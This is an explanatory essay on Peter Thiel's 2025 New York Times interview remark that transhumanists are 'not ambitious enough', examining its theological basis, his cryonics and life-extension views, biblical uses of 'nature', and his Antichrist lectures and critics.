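# Peter Thiel's remark that transhumanism is not ambitious enough

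## What did Thiel say, and in what order?

Peter Thiel is an American technology investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. On 26 June 2025 the New York Times published an hour-long interview with him on its podcast *Interesting Times*, hosted by Ross Douthat, then one of the paper's opinion columnists. A little over half an hour in, Douthat asked whether Thiel would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated before saying yes. Shortly afterwards Thiel said that, from a Christian point of view, the people who hope to transcend the human body through technology "are not ambitious enough".

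The subject was transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and death. *The End Is Only the Beginning*, in The American Scholar, dates it as a distinct school of thought to the 1980s, when philosophers, scientists and artists began to think hard about how technology might change human bodies and minds. Thiel compared transhumanism with Christianity, and the word itself has a religious history. An essay on the site of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford, traces "transhuman" to an 1814 English translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes the change in Dante's flesh as he rises into heaven. According to the essay, the scene represents the resurrection of the body, the Christian belief that God will raise the dead to imperishable bodily life.

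He had also funded the movement. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists him as an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and as a backer of a good deal of anti-ageing research. It adds that he had been largely absent from those circles for about a decade.

Douthat is a conservative and a Catholic, and both shaped his questions. He wrote for the Times from 2009 until he left in 2026 (Deseret News, 2026). In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the CBS News programme "60 Minutes" had hired him. He is still a correspondent there, and since October 2026 he has also written a weekly column for The Free Press (Katz, 2026).

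### Stagnation, and how big AI is

The interview opened with Thiel's stagnation thesis, his claim that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. He dates the change to the summer of 1969, when the Woodstock festival followed the July moon landing by three weeks. After that, he says, the hippies won and progress stopped. He blames a cultural change in which people grew afraid of growth and risk, and regulation followed. Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, a hostile column in The Nation, agrees that something slowed down and points out that left-wing historians such as Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner have described a long downturn from the early 1970s. But Heer rejects Thiel's explanation, arguing that Richard Nixon won, not the hippies, and that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher then won and deregulated, yet by Thiel's own account the stagnation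 is as bad as ever. Cannon (2025), in *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, raises a different doubt. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, thinks culture is changing faster than ever. He accepts that risk aversion has slowed some technologies, but suspects that many people also underestimated how hard things like flying cars would be. This objection seems harder for Thiel to answer, because an invention can fail to arrive even if nobody has become more afraid of risk.

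Medicine was one of Thiel's main examples. He argued that researchers and dying patients should take more risks, and he recalled that early modern thinkers had expected science to defeat death. *Do the Claims of A.I. Replace Orthodox Christianity?* (Mohler, 2025) quotes the passage at length. Thiel says there that science had to compete with Christianity, and that because Christianity promised a physical resurrection, science could not succeed without promising the same. This comparison, which he would draw again half an hour later, was quite sympathetic to the old ambition of defeating death. He then told a story from 1999 or 2000, when PayPal took its whole staff to a party that sold cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them.

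AI came up at about 28 minutes. Thiel, speaking in mid-2025, called it "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, and roughly compared it to the internet of the late 1990s. Since then, AI has come to write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of their research.

The next topics in the chapter list for Douthat's podcast *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel* are whether AI is too modest an ambition (33:20), and how the human race will evolve and whether it should (35:23). The part about the Antichrist, which gave the video version its title, starts at 43:40.

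### The survival question

Douthat began by saying that many people deeply involved in AI see it as a means to transhumanism. He said some have in mind a successor species, meaning biological or artificial beings that would take humanity's place, while others imagine a merger of mind and machine. He then asked six short questions in a row. The first three were whether all this was irrelevant fantasy, whether it was just hype, and whether people were raising money by pretending to build a machine god. He asked again about hype, then about delusion, and finally whether Thiel worried about it.

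Thiel answered, "Um, yeah," according to the New York Times transcript of June 2025, which Heer reprints at this point. The reply came straight after the last question, so it most naturally means that he did worry. But it is a brief answer to six questions, and Douthat did not ask which one Thiel was answering.

Instead Douthat said, "I think you would prefer the human race to endure, right?" This first form of the survival question is a statement about Thiel's preferences followed by a request for agreement, which Douthat plainly expected to get. Thiel said, "Uh". Douthat told him he was hesitating. Thiel said he didn't know, and twice began a sentence with "I would" without finishing it. Douthat said, "This is a long hesitation!" Thiel replied, "There's so many questions implicit in this."

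Douthat then rephrased the question, asking, "Should the human race survive?" Thiel said, "Yes." Douthat said, "OK," and Thiel went on, "But I also would like us to radically solve these problems."

Douthat asked the question in two similar forms, first asking what Thiel would prefer and then what ought to happen. Thiel said "Yes" to the second. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, stresses in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) that the first came directly after the talk of successor species and mergers. Torres counts Thiel among those who want to replace the present species, but still includes the "Yes" when quoting the exchange.

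Thiel did not say what "these problems" were, and he had not listed any just before using the phrase. He probably meant death, since he went on to describe the transhumanist ideal as a "radical transformation" of the natural human body into an "immortal body". Stonestreet and Morris, in *Transumanism is a Christian Heresy (and a False Gospel)*, a commentary from the evangelical Colson Center, read it that way, and so does Heer.

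### From surgery to the soul

Thiel then made a comparison that has attracted less notice than his hesitation, though his later remark depends on it. He brought up people who cross-dress and people who have surgery to change their sex, and treated both as cases of bodily transformation. He complained that such surgery changes too little, where a conservative guest might have been expected to call it unnatural. "We want more transformation than that," he said, adding that you should be able to "change your heart and change your mind and change your whole body". On this scale, which runs from clothes to organs to the entire person, transhumanism ranks well above surgery because it aims at a body that does not die.

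Thiel then described a still larger change, one that transhumanism falls short of. He said orthodox Christianity's critique is that "these things don't go far enough". Transhumanism changes only the body, whereas "you also need to transform your soul", and the whole self. (Here "orthodox" means traditional Christian belief, which is how Mohler, a Southern Baptist, uses it.) This is the full argument behind the remark, though the word "ambitious" had not yet come up.

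Douthat interrupted to say that he agreed religion should support scientific progress, but that in Christianity the perfected body and soul come through God's grace. He said someone who tries to achieve them alone "with a bunch of machines" is likely to become "a dystopian character". Thiel answered that the biblical tradition is about overcoming nature, with God's help. Douthat replied that most of the people trying to build a machine god think they are building immortality on their own, without God.

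Thiel used the famous words in reply to this. He said that the conversation was jumping around, then restated the critique he had been giving, that from a Christian point of view these people "are not ambitious enough".

After discussing the soul, Thiel wondered whether transhumanists were still ambitious even about the body. He brought up uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. "I'd rather have my body," he said, and he did not want "just a computer program that simulates me". His charge of too little ambition therefore applies to the body too, which a summary of the remark as "body but not soul" leaves out.

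### Whose criticism, and of whom

Thiel twice attributes the criticism to Christianity, once to its orthodox form and once to "a Christian point of view". He does not explicitly say that he agrees with it, and readers disagree about whether he does. Mohler treats Thiel as an outsider who has noticed what orthodox Christianity demands, and finds the remark impressive for that reason. Cannon takes the criticism to be Thiel's own and argues with him about it, but also believes that Thiel considers himself a Christian transhumanist.

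The wording gives some support to both readings. Thiel says "we want" when he asks for a change of heart, mind and body, but he speaks for orthodox Christianity when he gets to the soul. He probably shares the criticism. He had made the same point at least twice before, in 2022 and in a talk in May 2024. The American Conservative and Burning Shore's *God is a Fiery Accelerant* (2025) quote those versions, in which he said what a Christian critique "should" be, as people do when they recommend an argument. Still, a careful report of the interview would say that Thiel offered the remark as Christianity's criticism, rather than present it as a plain statement of his creed.

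Thiel's target also changes. In the sentence about body and soul, it is transhumanism. When he says "not ambitious enough", Douthat has just been talking about people who build AI, so "these people" most naturally means them. The two groups overlap, and Douthat himself linked them at the start by describing AI as a means to transhumanism. But a person can want a longer life without being interested in a machine god, and many AI engineers are not seeking immortality. "Thiel says transhumanists are not ambitious enough" is a fair summary of the whole passage, but slightly wrong about the sentence it seems to quote. Cannon complains that Thiel may not know enough transhumanists, since many of them hope for exalted minds as well as immortal bodies. This is a good reply to the earlier sentence, but it has less force against a remark about AI developers.

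### The transcript and the recording

The Times published an edited transcript, which is a poor guide to timing. It has dashes where Thiel breaks off, but a dash doesn't show whether the silence lasted half a second or five, and there is no mark before the "Yes". The only printed indication of the hesitation's length is Douthat's remark that it was long.

The editorial introduction to a 2026 issue of Comment, a magazine of Christian thought, describes rewinding the recording to be sure of what Thiel had said. It puts the exchange at about twenty seconds, from the first "Uh" to the "But" after the "Yes", and marks a pause before the "Yes" that the Times transcript lacks. The twenty seconds cover the whole exchange rather than one pause, since Douthat speaks four times in that stretch and Thiel speaks too.

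Transcripts made from clips also have faults. In the transcript accompanying Onishi (2025), a podcast episode on Thiel's religion in *Brad Unfiltered*, Douthat's line "You're hesitating" appears as "You're hesitant" and is attributed to Thiel. The transcribed clip also stops at "There's so many questions", two lines before the "Yes".

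## What did he mean by "not ambitious enough", and does the argument hold?

Thiel had been comparing technology's promises with Christianity's for more than a decade before the June 2025 interview, at least once on stage with Douthat. On 6 May 2014, the two joined N. T. Wright, an Anglican bishop and New Testament scholar, for a panel on "the hope of humanity". The Veritas Forum, the Christian non-profit that organised the panel, lists Douthat as the moderator in its podcast of the discussion, *What is the Hope for Humanity?* (2020).

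Two months after the panel, Thiel gave an email interview to America, a Jesuit magazine. He wrote that faith and technological progress "are not substitutes", and that treating them as substitutes does harm. He said some believers find it sacrilegious to hope for progress, while some enthusiasts expect technology to answer everything. He was already telling technologists that they had left something out, though more mildly than he would in 2025.

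He was also telling Christians that they and the transhumanists want much the same thing. In a conversation with Wright, quoted in Philosophy for Life's *On Peter Thiel, radical life extension, and the state*, Thiel said he was struck by "how similar" transhumanism and Christianity are. He said the part of Christianity he believed most strongly was that "death is evil" and that people should fight it in any way they can. Someone who believes this will not object to the transhumanists' wish to live forever.

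Thiel gave his fullest account of the background in a 2015 essay, *Against Edenism*, in First Things, a magazine of religion and public life. He argues that because the Bible begins in a garden and ends in a city, Christians should not dream of going back to Eden. He then takes up Faust, who in Goethe's play busies himself with reclaiming land from the sea. Thiel admits that it seems "slightly ludicrous" to forget one's immortal soul for such a project, but he sees no need to choose between them and asks, "Can we not do both?" His view that Faust is right to build but wrong to forget his soul contains nearly all of the later remark.

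Most of the essay defends the building. Thiel believes that "the forces of chaos and nature can and will be mastered", and he finds this mastery at the start of the Bible, when God gathers the waters so that dry land appears, and at the end, in a new earth that has no sea. He also argues that a person can live forever only in a place where no accidents can happen, a point he did not repeat in the famous passage. He complains that early modern thinkers such as Francis Bacon and Thomas Hobbes skipped this problem. If he is right, medicine could not make people immortal just by stopping ageing, because someone who never aged could still die in an accident.

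By July 2022 Thiel was making the remark in almost its final form. Mary Harrington, a contributing editor at the online magazine UnHerd, was teaching with him at a week-long seminar at Stanford, and asked him whether people could keep their humanity when technology was so transformative. Thiel told Harrington (2022) that the idea of an unchanging human nature is more classical than Christian. The Christian critique of transhumanism, he said, "should be that it's not radical enough", because transhumanism seeks to transform our bodies and not our souls. Harrington introduced the quotation by explaining that Thiel's objection to transhumanism is that "it isn't ambitious enough". That phrase, in her words rather than his, was therefore in print three years before the Times interview.

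### Thiel's own plans for his body

Thiel has invested in the physical side of transhumanism and signed up for it himself. Mollman (2023) gives the details in *Billionaire Peter Thiel says he's signed up to be cryogenically preserved*. In 2009 Thiel wrote that he stood against "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". The Telegraph reported in 2014 that he had arranged for the cryonics company Alcor to freeze him. He told the paper that people can accept death, deny it or fight it, and that he preferred to fight. His venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested early in Halcyon Molecular, which hoped to defeat ageing through gene sequencing and went bankrupt in 2012.

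Thiel does not seem to expect much from cryonics. In May 2023 he confirmed to the podcaster Bari Weiss that he had signed up to be frozen, but described it "more as an ideological statement" and said he didn't necessarily expect it to work. When Weiss asked whether he had signed up anyone he loved, he answered, "I'm not convinced it works", and added that people need to be trying these things. Many scientists would go further. Mollman quotes the neuroscientist Clive Coen, who calls cryonics "a hopeless aspiration".

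Thiel told Weiss that humanity hasn't even tried to conquer death, and that we should either do it or find out why it is impossible. He gives people credit for attempting a lot, even when the odds are poor. When he says that someone is not ambitious enough, he means that they have set out to do too little.

### Body and soul

The theological claim in the remark is that transhumanism promises less than Christianity, because it offers only a changed body.

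The comparison of promises seems right, judged by the two sides' own accounts. Wright and other traditional Christians expect immortal bodies, so the Christian promise includes what transhumanists want. The claim that transhumanism offers "only a changed body" is doubtful, and Cannon's complaint that many transhumanists also hope for exalted minds weakens it somewhat. But a brilliant person who lives for a thousand years can still be cruel, and Christians who talk about changing the soul are thinking of cruelty more than slowness of thought. A transhumanist who hoped to make people good by technical means would come closer to meeting the criticism.

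The comparison does not show which promise to believe, because being larger does not make a promise more likely to come true. Someone who doubts that souls exist will not feel that transhumanism has left anything out, so Thiel's argument works best against people who already accept a good deal of Christianity.

Thiel probably meant traditional Christianity in general, although the Times transcript printed "Orthodox" with a capital letter, which would normally mean the Eastern Orthodox Church. In 2022 he spoke simply of "the Christian critique", and every traditional church teaches the change of soul that he said was missing. The capital looks like an editor's choice about a word that Thiel spoke aloud. If he did mean the Eastern Orthodox Church, the Christian promise would be larger, because that church teaches theosis, a process in which a person comes to share in God's life and grow like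 God. Thiel would then be comparing an immortal body with becoming, in some sense, divine. The capital makes little difference even so, since the Catholic Church has a similar doctrine called divinization.

### Is "nature" missing from the Bible?

Thiel told Harrington, and later Douthat, that the word "nature" does not occur once in the Old Testament. He uses this claim to answer the objection that people should not change human nature. If the Bible has no concept of nature, the objection must come from somewhere else, and Thiel thinks it comes from the Greeks. He told Harrington that the Christian concepts are "more things like grace or original sin".

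Thiel is right that the word "nature" does not appear in the Old Testament, if he means the Hebrew text. According to *Nature*, a Bible dictionary entry on StudyLight, the Old Testament does not use the term, and the idea came from the Greek word *physis*. The political philosopher Leo Strauss made the same observation, and Thiel may have picked it up from him or his followers. Thiel once funded a conference on Strauss and Edmund Burke, according to Law & Liberty's *Is Peter Thiel a Prophet We Can Believe In?*.

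But the Catholic and Eastern Orthodox Old Testaments are longer and include the Book of Wisdom, which a Jewish author wrote in Greek. In the American bishops' translation, USCCB's *Wisdom*, people who do not know God are "foolish by nature" (13:1), and the Holy See's English text has "natures of animals" (7:20). The Greek word in both verses is *physis*. So Thiel's claim is false of the Bible that Douthat, a Catholic, uses. It is also false of the Eastern Orthodox Bible, which would be a problem for him if the capital letter were correct.

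A missing word is weak evidence in any case. The Israeli philosopher Yoram Hazony, replying to Strauss on the Cambridge Blog, points out that biblical Hebrew has no word for religion either, and nobody concludes that the Bible contains nothing about religion. He also thinks Hebrew has a word for the nature of a thing, *yetzer*, which comes from the verb "to form" and refers to the form or tendency of a given kind of thing. He doesn't rely on this much, because the biblical writers seldom used the word and preferred to contrast what is right in God's eyes with what is right in the eyes of men.

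The idea of a regular natural order is easier to find in the Hebrew Bible than the word "nature". The encyclopedia article *Natural Law* (Schmid, Langmeier, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites passages in Jeremiah and Job in which God sets laws for the sun, moon and stars. A Gifford lecture, *Within the Old Testament*, looks for something like natural theology, the attempt to learn about God from the world, in texts such as Psalms 19 and 104. But Schmid, who wrote the article's part on the Hebrew Bible, adds that in the ancient Near East the heavens obeyed a god's legislation and could in principle stop obeying it. The idea of fixed laws of nature came later. This partly supports Thiel, whose target is nature as something "eternal and unchanging". It does not justify human beings changing the order themselves, because in these texts that right belongs to God.

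The New Testament is harder for him. *Physis* occurs there 14 times, according to Bill Mounce's online dictionary entry *φύσις*, and the uses differ in what they imply about nature. When Paul's letter to the Ephesians calls people "by nature children of wrath", nature is the fallen state from which they need rescuing, which fits Thiel's view. But in Romans and 1 Corinthians, Paul also appeals to nature as a standard of proper conduct. And 2 Peter 1:4, the verse that Christians most often quote in support of theosis, refers to sharing in the divine "nature". A Christian argument about overcoming nature can hardly leave out the New Testament, whose vocabulary does not favour Thiel as the Old Testament's does.

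This weakens his attempt to show that Christians have no grounds for protecting human nature, but not the comparison of body and soul, which does not depend on the word.

### Who does the changing?

Douthat's objection in the interview, that perfection comes through God's grace and not through machines, is the most serious one Thiel has faced on this subject. Its force depends on what "ambitious" means. A Christian hopes for more than a transhumanist does but does not expect to bring it about. According to Philosophy for Life's summary, Wright made the same distinction when he said that people will get their immortal bodies at the second coming of Jesus and not through scientific advances. Christianity is more ambitious if we judge ambition by what people hope for, but transhumanism is more ambitious if we judge it by what they set out to do, as Thiel did with Weiss.

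Thiel's answer was that people are meant to overcome nature "with God's help". His earlier statements suggest what he may mean. In 2014 he told the magazine *America* that some Christians hear a call to be "active partners" in building the better world they hope for. In *Against Edenism* he asked readers to stay open to the idea that God "works through us" in building the kingdom of heaven, and that even Faust's land reclamation might be part of God's plan. On this view, an engineer can serve God's purposes without believing in God, and using technology to overcome nature is compatible with relying on God's help.

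That reply is reasonable when applied to the body. Christians have built hospitals for centuries without thinking that doctors were taking over God's work. But the soul was supposed to be the whole point of the remark, and the reply doesn't work there. If only grace can change a soul, then transhumanists are right to leave souls alone, and it is odd to accuse them of lacking ambition. If technology can help, Thiel needs to explain how, and he would be moving toward the "dystopian character" that Douthat warned about. He did not tell Douthat which he believes. Theosis doesn't solve the problem either, because although it involves human cooperation with God, the human share is purification and contemplation, not engineering.

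### Creation, the fall and heresy

The American Conservative's *Between Grace and Nature*, a friendlier response to the 2022 interview, calls the point about nature "obviously correct", at least for the philosophers' idea of a cosmos with no beginning or destination. But it adds that Thiel's list of Christian concepts, grace and original sin, leaves out creation. Christians believe that God made things of particular kinds and is bringing them to completion, as an acorn becomes an oak, so human beings should become more fully human. A Christian can therefore give up the Greeks' eternal nature and still have a reason to distrust plans for turning people into something else.

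This is a stronger objection to Thiel's position than a word count could be. He can't dismiss creation as a Greek idea, since the Bible opens with it and he relied on the opening of Genesis in 2015. He read it as the victory of order over chaos, but passed over God's repeated judgement, in the same chapter, that what he has made is good. The American Conservative objects to remaking human beings, not to technology in general. It sides with Thiel against people who want economies to shrink, and it describes humans as "subcreators" who join in God's work.

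A speaker in Holy Post's *Should Christians Seek Eternal Life Through Technology?*, a discussion that does not appear to be a reply to Thiel, proposes separating repair from remaking by asking whether a technology pushes back against the fall. In the speaker's view, cancer and broken bones are results of the fall, so treating them is fine, but being finite is part of having been created and is good. The speaker counts death as a result of the fall too, but thinks Christians should wait for God to undo it.

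Thiel made an argument in his conversation with Wright that makes this line hard to maintain. Nobody will offer people a pill that makes them live forever, he said, but they will be offered a cure for cancer and then one for Alzheimer's disease, and there will be a strong moral case for accepting each. If the cures keep coming, a Christian who approves of every step will end up with a very long life without having chosen it. The argument doesn't show that the cures will keep coming, and a very long life is not the resurrection. But anyone who welcomes medicine and fears life extension does need to say which cure should be the last.

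The harshest Christian reply came after the 2025 interview, when Stonestreet and Morris called transhumanism a heresy. They mean that it sees the problems of a fallen world correctly but offers a false gospel of "technological godhood" to solve them. They agree with Thiel that death is an enemy and that the longing for immortality is central to human beings. Like Douthat, they disagree with him about who provides immortality.

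Thiel's critics are wrong to add that he is reviving Gnosticism, the ancient heresy that, in their account, treats the mind as the true self and the body as separable from it. That fairly describes some hopes for uploading, but Thiel prefers his body to an upload, so he agrees with his critics on this question.

### Have AI builders given up on the body?

Thiel's doubt about the physical ambition of AI builders is a factual claim that can be judged separately from the theology. He suggested that they had moved from cryonics to uploading, which he called a step down.

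Thiel gave Douthat no figures for this, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and the most prominent AI executive, does not fit the claim well. According to Mollman, Altman had by 2023 put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that tries to lengthen healthy human life. He was still interested in bodies, at least as an investor. There is also still interest in preserving bodies. *Should we try to live forever?*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, discussed whether people could one day go into some kind of stasis.

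But the Altman case could also support Thiel. Retro's stated aim is ten more years of healthy life, whereas Halcyon Molecular, which Founders Fund backed years earlier, aimed to defeat ageing altogether. If that difference is typical, investors still care about the body but have become less ambitious. Two companies are far too few to show that it is typical, and Thiel himself says immortality would arrive one cure at a time, so ten years could be a sensible place to start.

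Whether uploading is a step down depends on what an upload would be. Thiel assumes it would be a copy that "simulates" him while he stays dead. If so, uploading gives up what people wanted from cryonics, which was to wake up again. Many supporters of uploading believe instead that a person is a pattern that could run on other hardware, so an uploaded person would survive in every way that matters and be easier to repair than flesh. They would call uploading the more ambitious plan. Cryonics has a similar problem, because freezing and reviving a brain might damage it, and the Clearer Thinking episode raises the question of how much damage a person can take before they are no longer the same person. Thiel's preference for his body is easy to understand, and most Christians would share it. But only people who already agree with him about what a person is would take it as evidence that AI builders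 have become less ambitious.

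## How does the remark fit with what Thiel says about the Antichrist?

Soon after complaining that AI builders attempt too little, Thiel warned Douthat about people who want to stop them. He described this danger in terms of the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition is a final deceiver opposed to Christ. Thiel uses the word for the ruler of a totalitarian world state, and sometimes for the state itself. In *Part II*, an earlier Hoover Institution interview with Peter Robinson, he also spoke of forerunners of the Antichrist, such as Nero and perhaps Napoleon.

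### From catastrophe to world government

Thiel's argument begins with existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People who fear nuclear war, climate change or dangerous AI want somebody to control the danger, and no single country can. Thiel told Douthat that the "default political solution" to all these risks is "one-world governance", which Joe Lonsdale quotes in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*.

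Thiel expects such a government to be totalitarian. To prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, for example, it would have to watch what everyone did on their computers. Lonsdale traces the idea of an evil one-world state to the Book of Daniel, in which the last of four beasts is a kingdom that devours the whole earth. Thiel restates the 1940s slogan "One world or none" in biblical terms, as a choice between Antichrist and Armageddon. He uses Armageddon, the last battle in the Book of Revelation, to mean a catastrophe that destroys civilisation, such as nuclear war.

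Thiel still has to explain how one person could come to rule everybody. He complained that in the old novels about the Antichrist, the villain gives hypnotic speeches and people simply submit. He thinks fear is a more believable method. His Antichrist would "talk about Armageddon nonstop" and promise "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians (5:3).

The verse gives him less support than he suggests. In it, Paul warns that sudden destruction will come when people say "peace and safety", but he does not mention the Antichrist. The "man of sin", whom Christians usually identify with the Antichrist, appears in the second letter. The political step is also doubtful, because countries have limited nuclear tests and banned chemical weapons by treaty without merging into one state. Thiel admitted to Douthat that the fear of nuclear weapons had not produced a totalitarian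 world government.

### Greta Thunberg and Dr. Strangelove

In the interview, Thiel compared two kinds of people who might take over the world. He said he could imagine a Dr. Strangelove, a mad scientist like the one in Stanley Kubrick's film, doing it in the 17th century. In our world, he said, it is "far more likely to be Greta Thunberg", the Swedish climate activist. His point was that people now fear science too much to follow a mad scientist, so someone who promises to stop science has a better chance. Some reports describe this as Thiel calling Thunberg the Antichrist.

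Thiel was harsher three months later, in private lectures in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying there that the Antichrist of this century is a "Luddite who wants to stop all science", and adding, "It's someone like Greta". He also named as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" Thunberg, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Thiel had helped to fund. AFP's headline, *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), is therefore a fair summary of the lectures, though not of the interview.

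### Douthat's two objections

Douthat doubted that fear alone would be enough. He could imagine the world submitting to someone who promised safety from AI, but only after a burst of new technology had made the danger feel real. He thought the ruler would also need advanced technology to monitor everyone. Thiel answered that environmentalism is already powerful, especially in Europe, though he was not sure it could create a one-world state. He later argued that the world has in a sense already submitted, since other countries defer to American regulators on new drugs and nuclear reactors.

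That answer makes the theory very broad. If ordinary drug regulation is an early form of the Antichrist's rule, it is hard to think of a safety rule that isn't. The answer also doesn't resolve Douthat's objection. AI has advanced so quickly since mid-2025 that the burst he described may have begun. If he is right, the people speeding up AI are helping to create the panic that Thiel fears.

Douthat's other objection was that the Antichrist might forbid further progress and still be very pleased with what Thiel's own company, Palantir, had built so far. Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think that was what he was doing. Douthat said he didn't think so either, and Thiel moved on to the American regulators without explaining why such a ruler could not use Palantir's software.

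He came closer to an answer in San Francisco. According to the leaked transcript in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'*, a hostile commentary, Thiel said that people start companies like PayPal or Palantir as alternatives and "get partially co-opted", but that the companies will never be "simply in sync with DC". Thiel concedes much of Douthat's point here, because a government can use a company's products even if the company doesn't agree with it about everything.

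### Why stopping science would be a spiritual danger

Thiel has a religious reason to go further than most opponents of regulation, who complain about lost growth or lost cures. He had just told Douthat that the biblical tradition is about overcoming nature with God's help. If salvation includes overcoming nature, and God works partly through inventors, then a ruler who stops invention is getting in the way of salvation. Thiel's complaint that transhumanists would change people too little therefore shares a premise with his fear of an Antichrist who would stop the change altogether.

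AI matters so much here because Thiel sees little else that could end the stagnation. *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing his views, lists among his premises that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. This may explain why he criticizes AI builders only mildly for leaving out the soul, but puts AI's critics in the Antichrist's army.

The religious version of the argument has a gap, though. If Douthat is right that grace changes the soul, a ruler who bans machines cannot prevent that change. Christians have kept their faith under governments that allowed them very little. A ban on machines could leave people poorer and sicker, but it would threaten their salvation only if technology contributes to it.

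### A false version of eternal life

An older Christian fear is nearly the opposite. Christians long expected the Antichrist to look like Christ and offer an imitation of what Christ offers. Christ offers eternal life in an imperishable body, so a man who promised undying bodies through technology, with no need of God, would fit that description well, and better than a climate activist does.

Thiel and his friend Sam Wolfe describe this tradition in an essay for First Things, *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025). They quote Hippolytus, an early Christian writer who expected the Antichrist to appear as a lamb but be a wolf within, and they discuss a Renaissance fresco in which he looks exactly like Christ. They ask whether science will "summon or suppress the Antichrist". IBTimes UK's *Peter Thiel Warns AI Could 'Summon the Antichrist'* turned half of that question into a warning about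 AI that Thiel and Wolfe did not give.

The first book they examine is Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), a story about sailors who reach an island called Bensalem. A secretive college of scientists there has planes, submarines and weapons stronger than any in Europe. Thiel and Wolfe think that Joabin, a wise man who befriends the narrator, secretly runs the island and is the Antichrist, partly because they translate "Bensalem" as "son of peace" or "son of safety". They infer that Joabin will use the island's inventions to conquer the world. Their reading shows that Thiel can imagine an Antichrist who rules through science.

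But he and Wolfe think that this kind of Antichrist is out of date. They argue that people stopped trusting science after Los Alamos, where American scientists built the atomic bomb, so a would-be ruler now has to exploit fear of science. Their example is Adrian Veidt, the billionaire in Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, who fakes an alien attack to frighten the United States and the Soviet Union into forming a world government. This only partly answers the older fear. The bomb may have made people afraid of weapons, but they still want to live, and a false promise of eternal life appeals to that wish.

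The essay comes closest to the question of immortality when it discusses *Gulliver's Travels*. Jonathan Swift's Struldbrugs cannot die but go on ageing, and they envy the dead. Thiel and Wolfe call them "the wretched subjects of the Antichrist" and compare the red spot on their foreheads with the mark of the beast in Revelation. This is a serious warning about endless life, but a transhumanist could accept it, because the Struldbrugs suffer from the decay that life-extension researchers hope to prevent. They are also born immortal, so science did not cause their condition.

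The last work the essay discusses is the Japanese comic *One Piece*, whose villain, Imu, rules the world's oceans. Imu helped found a government that has lasted eight hundred years, and so appears to have escaped death. Thiel and Wolfe identify Imu with the Antichrist and complain about "sclerotic gerontocracy", yet they do not ask whether the prospect of a ruler who never dies is a reason to worry about defeating death. That seems an obvious question for Thiel, since he wants people to try to defeat it.

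They end by rejecting both Antichrist and Armageddon. They write that the Christian answers "Neither" and prays for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow (2026) objects that this is a false choice. He points out that in the Bible the Antichrist brings Armageddon about and meets his end there, so the only possible answer is "both". He also asks why two writers so interested in the Antichrist show no interest in Jesus Christ.

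Farrow's title refers to the *katechon*, a restrainer who, in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, holds back the "man of sin". He thinks Thiel and Wolfe have cast the technology entrepreneur in this role, as someone who keeps inventions moving too fast for any world government to capture. Farrow doubts that such people are fit for the role, since they promise to make life "Edenic, and death optional" and may be trying to escape God's judgement. The word "Edenic" is unfair to Thiel, who wrote *Against Edenism*, but the complaint about death is harder to dismiss. For Farrow, a person who will not die avoids the judgement that follows death, so life extension is a spiritual matter even if it leaves the soul unchanged. In his remark, Thiel treats the immortal body as good but insufficient, and does not consider that it might be a way of hiding from God.

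### San Francisco, Rome and Nashville

The ACTS 17 Collective, a non-profit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry, hosted Thiel's four private lectures in San Francisco, which began in September 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives a fairly friendly account of them. Thiel called himself a "small-o orthodox Christian", which confirms that the capital letter in the Times transcript was a mistake. He named the United States as the natural candidate for both restrainer and Antichrist, because it is strong enough to resist a one-world state or to become one. He also counted tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system" that already exists.

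In March 2026 Thiel gave four invitation-only lectures in Rome, a few blocks from the Vatican. The Catholic universities initially associated with the series later denied any official involvement, according to an Associated Press report cited by the National Catholic Reporter. One of his best-known critics there was Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised Popes Francis and Leo, as The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* notes. Thiel later recalled that a priest, evidently Benanti, had publicly asked whether Thiel should burn at the stake for "heresy against the liberal consensus". Thiel acknowledged that this was a charge of political heresy. It concerns his attitude to democracy, not his account of body and soul.

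*Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, attacked his religion more directly. Fortune (2026) quotes it as saying that Thiel "does not believe humanity can be redeemed" and charging that he wants a rich elite to replace democracy and guard people against the Antichrist. The first claim fits poorly with the 2025 interview, where Thiel spoke of God's help and of the need to transform the soul. Nothing he told Douthat suggests he thinks redemption is impossible.

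The quarrel then extended to Pope Leo XIV, who had issued an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and called for regulation. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, Thiel said that Leo was inadvertently working for the Chinese communists, because the encyclical might slow American AI while China ignored it. The audience laughed. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian, told the National Catholic Reporter that the remark showed a war mentality, in which anyone who isn't with us is working for the enemy.

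The Aspen complaint is in some tension with the Antichrist theory. If China will ignore calls to regulate AI, those calls are unlikely to produce a single world government. Thiel could reply that both outcomes are bad, but he would need to say which he thinks is likely.

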